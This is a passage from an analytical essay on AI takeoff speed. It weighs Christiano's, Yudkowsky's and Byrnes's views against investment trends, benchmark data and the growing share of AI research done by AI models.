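Even if investors would eventually smooth out jumps in progress, they may not have time. Yudkowsky argued that even stock markets, which anyone can enter, react late and sharply. He had been reading about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, for several weeks before related share prices swung. Christiano was unimpressed, and noted that the market had drifted down 2.5% over two weeks and then fallen 1.5% in a few days.

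The week before, Yudkowsky had asked whether Christiano's forecast would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said the forecast would have been wrong in that case, because some of its important assumptions would have failed. The obvious one is the assumption that a huge industry would have had time to grow up around AI.

That industry has grown quickly. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that once spending on a single project to build AGI passed $50 billion, an outside observer should start to lean slightly towards Christiano's picture. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. This is only a plan, but Christiano's prediction about investment looks good so far. The growth in investment doesn't show whether the money is going into the right methods.

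### Byrnes's argument for an overlooked method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that AI funding is going into the wrong approaches. He doesn't think language models will ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He argues that since people can do this, some algorithm can too. Byrnes expects researchers to find a different kind of AI, closer to the brain, that will go from seeming irrelevant to being far more capable than people in two years at most, and possibly in a single training run.

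Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million units with much the same structure, which suggests one general learning method repeated many times. The instructions for building it must be fairly short, because humans have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to cover the rest of the body. Yet people later used the same brain to develop farming, science and rockets, none of which it had evolved to do. There are dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and nobody has turned any of them into a program that can do what it does. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to be discovered.

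Byrnes also thinks the new method will need very little computing power. Different methods improve at different rates as compute grows, as the LSTM and the Transformer do, so we can't use the curves for language models to predict what a new method would need. Based on his beliefs about the brain, he guesses that a human-level system could train and run on something like one gaming card. That would be at most a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest language model of 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that much compute, and owning large data centres would give the big companies no control over who built the system first.

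Byrnes expects it to take between zero and 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive brain-like system to one that is better than people at nearly everything. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario written by people who expect language models to reach that level, puts the same step at millions of person-years. The difference comes from how the systems learn. A language model starts by imitating human text, which makes it useful early but may make it hard to get beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the difficulty would come before it was useful, and whatever got it to human level would probably take it further. Byrnes compares this with deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up with no grammatical language around them and created one.

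A supporter of gradual progress could object that developers would use AI's advantages over people, such as speed and the ability to run many copies, early on to make up for its weaknesses. Those advantages would then already be in use when AI reached human level. Byrnes accepts this for any single advantage. But he says a gradual takeoff also needs some bottleneck that lets a system be impressive while keeping it below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of further work, and he can't think of one.

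His disagreement with other people who expect a fast takeoff is easiest to see in a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

If a step takes a million person-years, a thousand human researchers would need a thousand years, but a million AI researchers could do it in one. A fast takeoff in that case depends on AI doing the research. If the step takes only 30 person-years, 30 people can finish it in a year with no help from AI. Byrnes expects something like the second case, so his takeoff doesn't need a feedback loop, although one could shorten it.

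### Why has nobody found it already?

Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely appear many years after somebody could have invented them. His few exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that caught on in 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that still had no proof when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. An answer can take a long time to find even when the reward is large, and the delay doesn't show that the answer is complicated.

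A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 167 years after Riemann stated it. The long wait supports Byrnes's point. But he had also said he didn't know whether billions of dollars would have been enough to solve it, and the proof came a few years after AI investment reached that scale. Heavy funding may not lead to every important idea, but it makes it harder to assume that one will stay hidden for decades.

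One reader of the essay proposed a better version of the objection, arguing that people will see an incomplete form of the new method working before anyone has a complete one. Byrnes expects the incomplete forms to get about as much attention as probabilistic programming (writing programs that reason about uncertainty), which has a few niche uses and some enthusiastic supporters. Language models make this neglect more likely, because most people won't care about a new method until it does something language models can't. Another reader hoped that a system using the new method would at least learn badly before it learned well, which would give people some warning.

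Other readers disputed the evidence from the brain. Some thought the cortex was messier than a language model, and so a strange example of a simple core. One thought the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does, and that AI lacks something like the older parts of the brain beneath it, in which case human-level AI might be a language model with additions. Another pointed out that several newer designs match the Transformer without clearly beating it, so perhaps the design matters less than the amount of compute. The reply was that all these designs might share a limit because they belong to the same general approach.

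The claim about a single gaming card looks especially doubtful. A brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each one needs a single byte of memory, the total is 100 terabytes, as much as about 3,000 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Brain connections are not the same as network parameters, but the estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for one card to be enough. Byrnes's wider argument could still hold, since many companies and governments could buy even 3,000 cards.

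### Is deep learning before 2012 a fair precedent?

Byrnes uses 2012 only as evidence about timing. Deep learning was a backwater until then, and 11 years later it had produced GPT-4, so he thinks nobody should rule out a new method becoming dominant by the early 2030s. His overall argument also resembles the story of AlexNet, where a small group beat everyone else with cheap hardware and an unfashionable method.

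The comparison holds for neglect, which a lot of money can even make worse. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because excitement about language models drew attention away from everything else. A well-funded field can also be slow to follow up an idea that works. Shulman, who expects fairly smooth progress, listed the failure to scale up neural networks faster in the 2010s among the field's mistakes.

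AlexNet shows that a working method can overtake a more popular one, but it is much weaker evidence that an unknown method exists. By 2012 neural networks had already done well on cheques, road signs and speech, so anyone who wanted to bet on them could have named the method and the people working on it. Nobody has built the system Byrnes describes, and it has no comparable record of smaller successes.

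The amount of work needed after AlexNet is also a problem for Byrnes's argument. In 2013, 16 teams used deep networks to label photographs, and 36 teams took part in the whole contest the next year. If each put in only one person-year, that is more than 50 person-years, and no single network beat a trained person at this one narrow task until 2015. Many teams duplicated each other's work, so the minimum needed was smaller, but it is hard to see why going from an impressive prototype to superhuman ability in nearly everything should take less work.

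In one respect, though, a breakthrough today could be more sudden than AlexNet. After 2012, the training compute of notable systems doubled about every six months, so it took nearly five years to grow a thousandfold. If somebody now found a method that worked well with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, a large company could try it with a thousand times more almost immediately, using the kind of hardware it already had in 2022. One reader warned that the new method might not run well on those chips. But if it did, the hardware overhang would be much larger than the one AlexNet benefited from. Heavy funding may therefore make it less likely that a good method is overlooked, but make the effects more abrupt if one is.

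### What happened after the money arrived

Some of the record since 2021 supports Christiano. GPT-3 had cost about $12 million to train, and Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view implied that somebody should be willing to spend $120 million on a successor. OpenAI later spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't be terribly surprised if GPT-4 stayed on trend in benchmarks but did not seem much smarter in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep pace with the scores, and most users did find GPT-4 much smarter. OpenAI had also accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

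The Transformer fits less well. Christiano guessed in 2021 that an LSTM with the latest improvements would need only about three times as much compute to match a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 77 times for models of 2017. Their LSTM may have lacked some of the improvements he had in mind, but the gap is large. Google was already spending heavily on language technology when its researchers invented the Transformer, so the Transformer looks like a big discovery in a well-funded area.

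Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero as another counterexample in a conversation with Christiano in late 2021. The program learned to play Atari video games about as well as people after roughly two hours of play. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view in an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. But DeepMind had mostly aimed for high scores, and its programs had played for far longer to get them. The boundary problem therefore arises again, because whether EfficientZero counts against the principle depends on whether learning from very little play was a field of its own.

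Two of Christiano's predictions about markets have also turned out badly. He guessed that income from OpenAI's Codex might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from $10 million in 2022, that gives $80 million for 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic's coding product was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. He also expected competition to reduce the high markup on Nvidia's chips. Instead, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 75% three years later. These results suggest that heavy investment smooths out change less reliably than he thought, although neither is a jump in what AI can do.

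#### Trend breaks since 2024

In 2021 Cotra said that sharp upward breaks in benchmark trends would count in Yudkowsky's favour, especially if models of a given size suddenly did much better than expected. Christiano agreed about large breaks of that kind.

OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, comes close to what they described. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. This large jump happened in a well-funded field. Part of the gain came from letting the model do much more computing before it answered, so it was not purely an advance in method.

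Broader measures show a speed-up and no obvious jump. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. In late 2025 it estimated that the best models' scores rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 it found that this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but perhaps every four months from 2024.

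| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error, halvings a year (change in 2012) | 0.13 | 0.73 | 5.6 |
| Epoch's index, points a year (change in 2024) | 8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| METR's task length, doublings a year (change in 2024) | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The three scales differ, and the earlier rate in the first comparison comes from a single pair of years, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. But they fit Christiano's expectation that a change in a large, busy field will be smaller than one in a neglected field. A smaller ratio can still matter a great deal. The best model METR tested in early 2025 managed tasks of about 50 minutes. After two years, that would grow to nine hours if it doubled every seven months, or 53 hours if it doubled every four months.

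Reasoning models may not explain the whole change, because Epoch's best estimate of its date is five months before OpenAI released the first version of o1. Growing resources were certainly involved. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded that July, draws on both measures and on Epoch's finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is more than threefold growth a year. The episode also discusses Anders Cairns Woodruff's argument that the improvements have not come from AI becoming more expensive, which matters because a reasoning model can use far more compute on each answer.

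Google DeepMind has reported no such speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had been rising steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. People outside DeepMind can't check the index, and a steady rise could hide a speed-up if later points are harder to gain. The report is still useful evidence, because a company in the middle of a sudden takeoff would probably have noticed it.

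### When AI does some of the research

Unlike AlexNet, today's models help build their successors, and their share of the work is rising quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain.

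Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether models can choose good experiments, a skill at which many people expected humans to stay ahead for longer. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding program ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, the model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model nine months earlier was less than a third as efficient as the best expert attempts. Eight tasks are a small sample, but on them models went from below the best expert attempts to above them within a year. On ImageNet, programs took about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

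These results count against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research tools like search engines and programming software. If the models can choose experiments better than experts, they may find the next method themselves. Byrnes anticipated this and said it would hardly matter to him, since he is worried about what happens after somebody finds the method.

Even if AI does a large share of research work, the speed-up may not be large. If AI does a fraction *s* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at the same speed as before, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

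| Share of work done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

This model is crude, since AI can also save people time on work they still lead. But it shows how AI could take over a quarter of the research without causing a dramatic change, and why the last few per cent would matter most. It may also explain DeepMind's report. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By the end of November, DeepMind's view had shifted somewhat. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

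Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about bottlenecks of this kind in 2021. Christiano had predicted that AI would double the productivity of AI research, and Yudkowsky asked whether that prediction would fail if every part of the research sped up except the journal editors. Christiano answered that he meant the improvement in total output, including the effect of all real bottlenecks, so he would be wrong if a human gatekeeper held everything back forever. He added that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds, because they would start using a large unused capability all at once. Companies that hand work to their models as soon as the models can do it are making that kind of jump less likely.

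We can't use the years after 2012 to estimate how strong this feedback will be, because AI did practically none of the AI research in that period. The finding that rivals caught up within 13 months also may not apply to a future breakthrough. In 2013 any good team could read the paper and retrain the network with its own people. If a company's best model does most of the research, a rival without a similar model has to copy the results with slower researchers.

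Christiano's own reasoning also implies that feedback could make his principle fail. He told Yudkowsky that he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because so much new effort would find many improvements at once. Automated researchers could increase effort that much without anyone's budget growing tenfold. The simple formula gives an increase of about a third when they do 26% of the work, which is far less than tenfold, but a full tenfold increase when they do 90%.

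The same increase in effort would make an overlooked algorithm easier to find. Suppose human researchers have a 1% chance of discovering one in a given year. Ten times as much research would raise that chance to nearly 10%, and the discovery would be most likely to come just as AI was taking over the research. Shulman treated the two events as separate when he called their coincidence an additional miracle, but automated research could cause both.
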